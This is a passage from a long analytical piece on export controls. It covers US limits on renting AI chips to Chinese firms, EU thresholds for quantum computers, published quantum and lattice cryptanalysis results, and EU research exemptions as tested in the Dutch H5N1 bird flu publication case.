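| H200s to an American company's data centre in Singapore, for its own work | No licence if the supplier files the reports |
| 1,000 H200s to a Dublin data centre that will rent them to the Shanghai company | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| The same rental for a shopping site's recommender system | Exempt from the data centre control |

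The H200 appears in five of the six rows, with the same specifications in each. The list entry determines which chips the rules cover, but the outcome for a covered chip depends on ownership, location and purpose. These are also the criteria for a catch-all control, but US law applies them only to listed chips and assigns a number to the result.

A system based on who the customer is would be harder to defeat by redesigning a chip, because slowing the chip's connections does not change who rents it. It is also harder to apply, because a data sheet lists a chip's total processing performance (TPP), but no comparable document shows who ultimately owns a customer, and that owner may change after a share sale.

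Companies that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have another complaint about the rule, which Morrison Foerster says makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese customers. Congress may yet provide a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the bill was still pending in early December.

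### What the controls have done to China's supply

China does not publish a count of its AI chips, and smuggled chips do not appear as AI chips in customs data. Estimates of the controls' effect therefore rely on indirect evidence.

Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20–25% of its data centre revenue. China's share fell to the middle single digits in the quarter when the revised criteria took effect and removed the A800 and H800 from sale. But the figures record where Nvidia's customers were, so a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia and used by a Beijing company counted as a sale outside China.

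Evidence from Chinese buyers also suggests that the controls limit access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, November 2026) reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Buyers would not pay a rising premium if they could easily get the chips another way, although strong demand elsewhere also raises prices. The black-market sales also show that some racks reach China despite the controls.

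The number of restricted chips that reach China is disputed. Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up there. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Matching the TPP of 1.2 million H100s would take about eight million H20s. If the true figure is at least half the estimate, illegal supply has mattered more than the chips Nvidia designed to stay within the thresholds.

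Megaspeed, a company with reported Nvidia deals worth $12 billion, is one suspected channel for AI chips into China. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone there, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, but this has not been proven.

Diversion is a poor argument against the thresholds themselves, though. 3A090 correctly covered the chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate, but the checks on buyers failed. The remedy is better enforcement or the kind of ownership test that BIS has now adopted. The H800 is a better example of a failed threshold, because the entry did not cover it and Nvidia sold it openly.

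Critics also argue that controls create competitors, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which can spend the money on its next chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Huawei processors and was about 1.7 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip system of that time. It needed about four times as much electricity, which may be acceptable in a country that can build power stations quickly.

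Huawei's main weakness is production volume. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned against taking comfort from this. Separate controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory help keep that number down. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 3A090 existed, and its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it. More American sales would probably have slowed Huawei's growth somewhat, but China would still have wanted to make its own chips.

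The argument that export controls on chips encourage domestic substitution becomes stronger with time. The controls are most effective while Chinese alternatives are scarce, and each year of protected demand gives Huawei and its suppliers a chance to improve. A planner may accept that drawback if they expect the next few years to decide which country leads in AI, but they have more reason to worry about it if they expect the contest to last decades.

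Within days of the November rule, some sellers told smaller cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, which cites CNBC. The rule allows rentals of up to 12 million TPP, but sellers that refuse all of them don't have to check whether each rental is within the limit. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so this figure overstates the computing that Chinese companies have permanently lost.

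SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training home and keep running finished models on rented chips abroad. The 12 million TPP threshold gives them a reason to do so, because training a large model requires one tightly connected cluster that quickly exceeds it, while a company can answer users' questions from many small, unlinked data centres. Training at home would make developers more dependent on the chips already in China, whether made by Huawei, licensed by BIS or smuggled in.

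## Quantum computers and published quantum algorithms

Governments put quantum computers on control lists before anyone had built one that could break a modern code, whereas the United States began to control AI chips when Nvidia was already selling them in large numbers. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits that can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. For a few problems, including some whose difficulty protects secret messages, this allows methods far faster than any known for ordinary computers. Annex I covers the more capable machines as goods, but the methods are mathematics, which researchers usually publish.

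### Entry 4A506

The EU entry for quantum computers, 4A506, joined Annex I in November 2025 as part of the 500 series. It combines the number of qubits with their error rate, because a large machine that makes constant mistakes may be less useful than a small, accurate one. The measure of accuracy is the average error of the C-NOT gate, an operation that flips one qubit if a neighbouring qubit is 1. The European Commission's November 2025 text has eight bands:

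| Qubits | Highest C-NOT error covered | About one error in |
|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 operations |
| 100–199 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 200–349 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 500 |
| 350–499 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 333 |
| 500–699 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 250 |
| 700–1,099 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 200 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 167 |
| 2,000 or more | Any | – |

Only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working" count. A fully controlled qubit is one that the operator can calibrate, set to a starting state, use in operations and read out. Qubits are connected if the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of them, even if the pair are not neighbours and the chip has to pass information along a chain of qubits between them. Working qubits perform to the accuracy stated in the system's specifications.

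The control-list entry for quantum computers counts physical qubits. Engineers combine many of these into one logical qubit so that the computer can detect and correct errors as it runs. A computer with 2,000 physical qubits might provide only a few logical qubits, but exporting it requires a licence regardless of its error rate.

The entry does not cover annealing machines, which solve optimisation problems by letting a set of qubits settle into a low-energy state. Today's models cannot run the best-known codebreaking algorithms.

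The entry also covers qubit chips and control or measurement components specially designed for a listed computer. The matching software entry, 4D001, covers programs specially designed for developing those chips and components, but does not mention programs for developing the complete quantum computer. The technology entry, 4E001, covers both the components and the complete computer.

### Three machines and an atom array

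Manufacturers publish most of the figures needed to classify their machines. The results below apply the November 2025 criteria to figures from around the time of each machine's launch.

| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit at that size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow (2024) | 105 | 0.33% | 0.1% | No |
| Quantinuum Helios (2025) | 98 | 0.079% | 0.01% | No |
| D-Wave Advantage2 (2025) | More than 4,400 | Not applicable | Not applicable | No (annealing) |

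Google measured Willow's error for a gate closely related to the C-NOT gate. A second Willow chip, using another kind of gate, had an error of 0.14%, also too high for the entry to cover it.

Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits, and its error rate is about eight times too high for the controls on machines with 34–99 qubits to apply. The error threshold rises tenfold at 100 qubits, so with two more qubits and the same accuracy, Helios would need an export licence. Quantinuum may have had purely technical reasons for stopping at 98, but the change in threshold gives any manufacturer a reason to stop just short of 100, much as Nvidia kept its chips for China just below the export-control limits.

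The definitions matter most at the highest qubit counts. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in a grid of laser beams and kept them stable enough to serve as qubits. The 2,000-qubit band did not cover the array because the physicists did not perform two-qubit operations on the atoms, so they were not "connected".

### Where the numbers came from

Spain adopted a national control on quantum computers in 2023, and France followed in February 2024. The Quantum Insider's *France Advances Quantum Technology Export Controls under New EU Regulation Framework* (2024) describes the French order as using the same terms, such as "fully controlled" and "connected". By mid-2024 the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada had matching criteria, according to 3DTested's *mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. The United States added its own entry, 4A906,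 in September 2024. The copy of that entry in Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an online guide to US control numbers, starts with the same 34-qubit band and error limit.

Press reports called these measures bans, but they were licence requirements. The magazine New Scientist, which first reported the pattern, asked dozens of governments to explain the numbers. The British government refused, citing national security. A French official told the magazine that the limits came from years of negotiation in the Wassenaar Arrangement and rested on scientific analysis, but did not say who had done the analysis. The negotiations would explain the identical wording if each government adopted domestically a text that had stalled in the Arrangement.

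Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computer company IonQ, did not know who had chosen the numbers either. He suggested that they might reflect the point at which ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one. The memory required only partly supports this. An exact simulation of n qubits stores 2ⁿ numbers, which for 34 qubits takes about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. That is too much for a laptop but not for a large server.

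The higher bands may instead have been set with error correction in mind. The most widely studied form of error correction begins to help once the error per operation falls below roughly 1%. All the limits in the entry are below that level, so a machine with several hundred qubits that meets them could at least be used to practise error correction. This is a guess from the numbers, which governments could confirm or refute by publishing the analysis behind the limits.

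There are reasons to limit exports of quantum computers even though a 34-qubit machine is far from breaking codes. A buyer can study a small machine to learn how to build a larger one, and quantum computers have military uses besides codebreaking. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* is therefore wrong to argue that there is no logical reason for limits because the machines are so far from breaking codes. The harm to science is a better objection. DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), a page from Germany's research network, predicted that the controls would hold back international research and commercial development. Remote access limits that harm, since many researchers use quantum computers over the internet and, as with rented AI chips, the machine is not exported.

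### Factoring with a smaller machine

The number of qubits needed to break a code depends on the algorithm as well as the hardware. The standard example is RSA, a widely used encryption system whose public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes efficiently.

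Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, would take 20 million physical qubits. Craig Gidney, who works at Google, cut this to less than a million qubits running for less than a week in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Both estimates assume the same hardware: a square grid of qubits, each interacting only with its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per operation and a cycle time of a millionth of a second.

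Most of the reduction came from three changes:

1. **Smaller arithmetic.** Shor's method computes powers of a number, keeps only the remainder after division by N, and looks for the interval at which the results repeat. Earlier versions had to hold numbers as long as N itself. A 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher works instead with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, each about 22 bits long in Gidney's example, and adds up approximate results.
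2. **Denser storage.** Logical qubits that are waiting their turn go into a more compact error-correcting code.
3. **Less preparation space.** Some operations use up specially prepared quantum states, and a newer technique needs fewer qubits to make them.

The 2024 arithmetic needed about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 design, but it took about 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations instead of 3 billion. Gidney's main contribution was to cut the 2 trillion more than a hundredfold, so that saving qubits no longer required an impractical number of these operations.

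The new attack uses about as many qubit-hours as the old one. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, although both of Gidney's new figures are upper limits. But the new attack needs at most a twentieth as many qubits. For an intelligence agency, that matters more than the longer running time, because it can wait a week for an important key but cannot use a computer that nobody is able to build.

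The estimate fell by a factor of 20 without requiring better qubits. Entry 4A506 leaves much more room for such progress than the AI chip entry does, because it covers every gate-based machine with at least 2,000 working, connected qubits. A computer able to run either version of the attack would need a licence. The best argument for this threshold, which looks far too low for codebreaking, is that officials do not have to predict how much further the algorithms will improve.

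### The lattice results of November 2026

Because of Shor's algorithm, governments and companies are replacing RSA and similar systems with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The main replacements rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with the secret key but should be extremely hard without it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two such systems, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps the keys short but might help an attacker.

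On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a collection of results on lattices, found with unreleased versions of its Claude models. One is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an assessment by outside cryptographers, gives its running time as

n^(O(log n))

for a fixed number of structured components, where n is the size of each component. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial. To see how slowly it grows, take the simplified formula n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

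The real algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation that the simplified formula leaves out. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks are also impractical, but they need vastly less computation than the new algorithm. The new algorithm's advantage also appears as n grows, but both standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding components.

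The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects others to improve the attack soon, but is unsure whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, use the highest security level they can, and combine methods based on different mathematics. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure.

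Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, found that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that they weaken the mathematics behind the standards only slightly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition.

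### Do the lists cover the papers?

Neither Gidney nor the review group discusses export law, so the classification that follows is an inference from the wording of Annex I.

The technology entry for quantum computers, 4E001, is a poor fit for a codebreaking algorithm, because the algorithm does not increase a machine's number of qubits or reduce its C-NOT error. Gidney's use of better error correction does not change this, since the entry refers to the error before correction.

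Entry 5A004 is a closer match. It covers systems designed to defeat cryptography and obtain keys, passwords or readable text, and related entries cover software (5D002) and the technology to develop it (5E002). A finished program that turned public keys into private ones would clearly fall under 5D002. Gidney's paper contains sample code and detailed resource estimates, which could help someone write such a program. Anthropic's algorithm has a weaker connection to a product because it targets a mathematical problem that underlies real systems, rather than the systems themselves. Officials and exporters could reasonably disagree about whether 5E002 covers either paper.

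The second question does little to narrow this down, because the codebreaking entries have no numerical threshold. They depend on what a system is designed to do, regardless of its speed. Read literally, they make no distinction between a method that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and one that runs overnight on a laptop.

Both papers are in the public domain and therefore exempt, so anyone in the EU may send them abroad without a licence. The same applies to published code. Annex I's exemption for ordinary retail software does not cover information security programs, but its exemption for software in the public domain does.

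Anthropic shared its results with several members of the review group on 16 November, two weeks before publication. A European laboratory that sent a similar draft to a reviewer in Brazil could not rely on the public-domain exemption, because the draft would still be unpublished. The laboratory would have to argue that no control-list entry covers the draft or that the work is basic scientific research. The second argument is harder to make if the research aimed to break a particular system.

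### Publishing or waiting

Gidney gives a practical reason for publishing, which is that nobody can plan the replacement of RSA without knowing what resources an attack would require. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the vulnerable NIST standards and their replacements. Reports of failed attacks are also useful, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried to break it. The review group therefore urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had made.

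The case for delay rests on how long replacement takes. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies reported them to the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems off the affected cryptography in the first half of 2027. An attacker with a working method could use it until then, and for longer against slower organisations.

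Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US government bodies told the public the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But neither these bodies nor the companies named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about which ones they are, and several point to elliptic curves, a family of methods used across the web. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush to change algorithms and take down important systems. Officials could reduce that risk by naming the algorithms but withholding the method of attack, although attackers would learn where to look even from the names.

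Delaying disclosure also helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too. But both used models that are not yet available to outsiders, so defenders may have some head start. This evidence supports a delay of a few months, with a set disclosure date, better than it supports indefinite secrecy.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and also protects classified networks, is considering further restrictions on AI code-breaking research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The agency's proposals include security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. *NSA says it isn't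 slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that companies and independent experts said restrictions would harm national security.

These proposals would cover research that no control list covers well, because they would apply before there is a paper to publish or a program to export. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. If they became requirements, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of many encryption programs.

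## Research exemptions in EU law and the bird flu papers

Gidney's factoring paper and Anthropic's lattice results can leave the EU freely because both are already public. Whether unpublished work can leave freely depends on the General Technology Note, a few paragraphs at the front of Annex I that apply to the technology entries in categories 1 to 9. The note limits how much knowledge the list controls, then exempts part of what remains controlled.

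### The General Technology Note

Under the note, technology needs an export licence only if it is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. In Annex I, "development" covers every phase before serial production, including design research and prototype testing, so university work can easily fall within it. But "required" covers only the information responsible for the listed performance.

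*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), non-binding guidance for universities and research institutes, illustrates the word "required" with analogue-to-digital converter chips. Annex I lists these chips if they have a resolution of 16 bits or more and take over 65 million samples per second. Only information on how to meet both criteria at once is controlled. A document that explains how to reach that speed but not that resolution does not contain the required technology, and neither does a manual for making slower 16-bit converters.

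Some documents are too general to count as technology. The Commission's examples include sales brochures, safety data sheets, block diagrams without detailed data, and photographs that do not reveal dimensions or materials. A lecture on how converters work would normally be outside the control for the same reason.

If a text does contain required technology, the note still exempts it in three cases:

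- **In the public domain.** Anyone can already obtain the technology and is free to pass it on. Copyright does not count as a restriction.
- **Basic scientific research.** This is experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to gain new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".
- **Patent applications.** The exemption covers the minimum information necessary for an application.

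It is usually easier to check first whether the text contains required technology, although researchers often start with the exemptions. The people who did the work are well placed to answer this technical question, but whether their research is "basic" is a matter of judgement, and an official may disagree with them.

The exemptions also vary with the kind of item, as the general notes in the European Commission's November 2025 version of Annex I show:

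| | Technology, categories 1–9 | Nuclear technology, category 0 | Software, categories 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the public domain | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Basic scientific research | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Minimum for a patent application | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

Nuclear research is also less protected because Category 0 controls technology "directly associated" with listed goods, which is a looser link than "required". A nuclear engineer is therefore more likely to need an exemption, and also has fewer to choose from.

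The software column matters to almost every laboratory because researchers now routinely write programs. A physicist can send a colleague in Brazil an unpublished description of a basic research result. If a software entry covers the program that produced the result, the physicist can't send the program on the same grounds.

### Technology readiness levels

The Commission admits that the definition of basic scientific research, which has not changed for many years, is hard to apply. In its guidance, it suggests considering how mature the technology is and whether industry is funding the research.

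Technology readiness levels measure maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, which NASA developed for space technology. At level 1, researchers observe basic principles. At level 2 they formulate a concept for using them, at level 3 they show experimentally that the concept can work, and at level 4 they test it in a laboratory. A technology at level 9 works in its real environment.

The Commission generally regards the results of research at levels 1 and 2 as basic. It recommends assessing results at levels 3 and 4 case by case, and does not count anything higher as basic. SIPRI notes that national guidance also uses the scale.

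Work at levels 1 and 2 usually qualifies because there is no device yet to direct it towards. Researchers are still finding out whether an effect exists and what it might be good for. Their results are also unlikely to contain required technology, since nobody yet knows how to build something that reaches the threshold.

But the Commission does not treat a technology's level on the scale as decisive, because the scale measures how far the technology has developed, while the legal definition depends on the purpose of the work. A concept at level 2 may already have a customer waiting for it, and physicists may build a sophisticated, thoroughly tested detector purely to study particles.

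Industry funding is an indicator of applied research because a sponsor usually wants a product. Many contracts let the company review papers before publication or claim exclusive use of the results for a time. Funding without such terms is weaker evidence. But funding does not affect whether a result meets the technical criteria in a list entry. A converter that takes 100 million samples per second at 16 bits is listed even if a charity funded it.

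Whether the exemption applies depends on what the research produces, rather than what the researchers intended. Results can therefore fall outside the exemption even if the grant application, written years earlier, described the project as fundamental.

### A chip project from theory to prototype

Suppose a university group in Graz studies how timing errors limit converter chips and exchanges emails with partners in São Paulo about the work. The project starts with equations and ends with a prototype.

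| Stage | Level | What the emails contain | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of timing errors | 1 | Equations | No |
| Concept for a circuit that corrects them | 2 | Circuit idea and estimates | Very unlikely |
| Test chip: 16 bits, 40 million samples per second | 3 | Detailed layout | Probably not |
| Prototype: 16 bits, 100 million samples per second | 4 | Detailed layout and settings | Probably |

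The test chip is below the speed threshold, so its layout does not contain the required technology. It would if the group added notes on how to make the same design exceed 65 million samples per second.

Once it has a prototype, the group could still argue that the work is basic research, since level 4 calls for a case-by-case assessment. The argument is weak because building a fast converter is a specific practical aim, and it is weaker still if a chip company is paying and has the right to review the papers. The prototype itself is a good, so none of the research exemptions applies and the group needs a licence to post it to São Paulo.

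One of the Brazilian partners then spends a semester in Graz. The export happens when the visitor flies home with the layout files, and someone has to get a licence before then. According to the Commission, giving the visitor access to the files on campus is not an export. It is much harder to control what the visitor remembers. The training in Graz could also come under the rules on technical assistance, but only if the group knew or had been warned of a weapons use.

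A researcher travelling out of the EU can also need a licence. The Commission's general position is that a member of the Graz group should apply before leaving if they will open the layout on the university's server from, say, a hotel in São Paulo. For some member states, it depends instead on whether anyone else abroad gets to see the files.

A conference talk rarely causes a problem, since slides tend to show block diagrams and performance figures. If the slides do contain the detailed layout, it matters where the audience is. Showing them to a room in Lisbon keeps them inside the EU's customs territory, but live-streaming the talk to viewers in Brazil sends them outside it.

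The paper on the prototype is harder. Most of it will probably be uncontrolled, and the Commission expects only short passages of a typical article to reach the threshold. If the group wants to submit such a passage to an American journal, the Commission considers the general authorisation EU001 unusable, even though it covers many exports to the United States, because the group knows that the journal will make the article available worldwide. The group can remove the passage, restrict access to it or apply for an individual licence. If the publisher is outside the EU, the last person in the EU who decides to send the text has to be the applicant.

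The group can also file a patent application in any country without an export licence, as long as the application contains no more than the patent office needs. That can still be a lot of detail, because a patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, which puts the information in the public domain. Several European states can keep an application secret on defence grounds, but they may not do so for a fast converter with obvious civilian uses.

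### The manuscript that needed a licence

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to a scientific paper concerned research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another. Since a ferret's respiratory system resembles a human's, the altered virus might have been able to spread between people.

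The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and Fouchier submitted it to the American journal *Science*. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing details of the method before publication. It reversed this advice in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members remained opposed.

The Dutch government then raised a different objection. Annex I lists certain viruses, "whether natural, enhanced or modified", including highly pathogenic H5 bird flu. Entry 1E001 covers the technology required to develop or produce them. Unlike the entry for converter chips, the virus entry has no performance figure that early research might fail to reach. Detailed instructions for making a listed virus are therefore likely to count as required technology however new the research is, which left Fouchier dependent on the exemptions.

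Fouchier at first intended to publish his H5N1 study without an export licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes the Dutch government's demand for a licence as the first of its kind in Europe.

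On 19 April 2012 Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, defended the demand in the lower house of the Dutch parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), Bleker insisted that this was not a ban on publication. He said the manuscript documented a dual-use technology, so exporting it required a licence, and the government would weigh an application like any other. Henk van Gerven, a Socialist member, called it scientific censorship and proposed a motion to lift the restriction.

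Bleker had a valid point about the procedure, since a licence can be granted. Van Gerven described the effect of the requirement more accurately, because a researcher who is not allowed to send a manuscript to an international journal cannot publish there.

Fouchier applied under protest, and on 27 April Bleker granted the licence. The short letter announcing this to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cites only the American board's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. A longer ministry statement also mentioned health, safety and the freedom to publish. *Science* published the article in June.

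That September, three members of the government told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands had no policy or detailed rules for handling dual-use research at any stage, from the application for funding to publication. Officials had therefore relied on export law. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who worked on biosecurity policy, wrote in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the government thought an export licence was the only instrument it had.

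### The 2013 judgment and the 2015 appeal

The Erasmus centre objected to the licence requirement even though it had received the licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the centre went to the district court in Haarlem, relying on both research exemptions. Its lawyer argued that the methods in the manuscript were well known, and so in the public domain, and that the work was basic research because the team had only wanted to understand how bird flu spreads among mammals.

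The court rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons and that the exemptions should therefore be read narrowly.

On the public domain exemption, the judges found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by selecting and describing the genetic changes that made the virus transmissible. They took *Science*'s willingness to publish the article as further evidence that it contained something new.

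That reasoning is persuasive for this manuscript but works poorly as a general test, because the novelty that journals require also takes a paper outside the exemption. The test works only if a court separates the new passages from the rest, as the Commission's later guidance recommends.

On basic research, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The court added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because states would then be unable to meet their duty under Security Council Resolution 1540 to control the spread of biological weapons.

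Fouchier and the court disagreed about how to describe the experiment. Fouchier described what the team wanted to learn, which was whether H5N1 could become airborne in mammals and which mutations that would take. The court described what the team had to make to find out. Both descriptions are accurate, and many experiments can be described in both ways. For example, a chemist who tests a theory of bonding by making a new molecule has both a question and a product. If making the product always counts as a practical goal, the exemption covers only theory and observation, although the definition expressly includes experimental work.

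Fouchier's statements elsewhere appear to strengthen the court's position. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier had at other times presented the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Those are practical aims, though any virologist may have to state such aims in a grant application.

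The European Society for Virology took Fouchier's side in a letter. Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, told CIDRAP News that export licences were for tangible things that appear clearly on a list, and that applying them to a manuscript was a big departure. His description fit how officials had used the law, but the law's text had covered intangible transfers of technology for years.

Fouchier made the better criticism that Annex I did not name H7N9, a bird flu strain that had infected 135 people in China and killed 43 of them that year. He was planning similar experiments with H7N9 and, because it was not listed, did not expect the judgment to affect them. A list of named pathogens will always lag behind new outbreaks, much as a speed threshold lags behind new chips.

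In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether either exemption applied. The Erasmus centre had applied for and received a licence, so it had suffered no damage and had no legal interest in the case. The appeal court found that neither the government nor the district court should have considered the complaint.

The Dutch government maintained that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. That is hard to accept, since the only judgment in its favour no longer stood, though Fouchier had not won either. Van der Bruggen believed that the 2011 rules still applied in practice, and that a researcher who wanted a ruling would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one. Few people would choose to test a criminal law this way when the government might grant the licence.

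After the 2015 outcome, the 2013 reasoning therefore has no authority as a precedent, though it remains the fullest judicial discussion of the exemptions in the dispute. Enemark concluded that European scientists could not tell whether they needed a licence to publish this kind of research, and called this uncertainty highly unsatisfactory given the penalties.

### Is a manuscript in the public domain before publication?

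The argument in Haarlem was about methods that others had already published. A bolder argument would be that a manuscript bound for an open journal should be treated as public because it is meant for everyone to read.

Annex I exempts technology that "has been made available", so its wording counts against exempting research that has yet to be published. The European Commission agrees that an intention to publish is not enough, and says that releasing controlled technology without a licence could itself break the law. On this reading, a researcher may need a licence to submit an article to a journal, but anyone can send the article anywhere once the journal has published it online.

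On this reading, the exemption protects readers, teachers and later researchers but, oddly, not the person who made the discovery. Even if the first author broke the law by publishing, the Commission does not hold the violation against somebody who later cites the article. The opposite reading would make the exemption far more useful to scientists, and US rules come closer to it by excluding much research intended for publication from export controls.

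The EU has a good reason for its stricter reading, however. If intending to publish were enough, a company could email a controlled design to a foreign customer, promise to publish it next year and then change its mind. A legislator could close that loophole by exempting only manuscripts submitted to journals that anyone can read, but Annex I contains no such rule. The loophole is also irrelevant to work such as Fouchier's, where the concern was that the article would become public.

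The Commission treats information as being in the public domain even if a journal charges for access or requires registration, provided that everyone is allowed to pay or register. Information is not in the public domain if its owner decides individually who may see it. A laboratory that considers each request for a design therefore needs a licence to send it, but would not need one if anyone could buy access to the design from a publisher.

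Publishing in an EU journal may still count as an export. Van der Bruggen thought that an article in a Dutch journal would not formally need a licence, but pointed out that it could spread around the world within minutes. The EU definition of an export covers downloads, so it appears to include publishing in an online journal with a server in Amsterdam and readers in Brazil. Publishing in a printed journal with subscribers only in the EU would not count, but virologists would probably not want to publish in one.

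A review article raises the opposite difficulty, because combining public information does not turn it into controlled technology, even if the resulting guide would help a weapons maker more than one new measurement would. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need their manuscript because similar methods were already in print. Enemark replied that publication also assembles scattered information and explains it clearly, so the reader needs less time and skill. That is a sensible point about risk, but it does not change whether the information is controlled under the law.

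Enemark proposed an option between refusing a licence and allowing full publication. After peer review, the authors would list the foreign scientists who needed the details, and the government would license the export only to them. Fouchier had estimated that about a thousand experts could have received his results this way.

The proposal probably needs less new law than Enemark supposed. EU rules already allow global authorisations covering several named recipients in several countries. The Dutch government had told the Tweede Kamer in March 2012 that full disclosure to a limited group was one of its options. The practical objections are more serious. A thousand recipients are unlikely to keep a secret for long, and a laboratory not on the list cannot check the results.

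### Research planned for two uses

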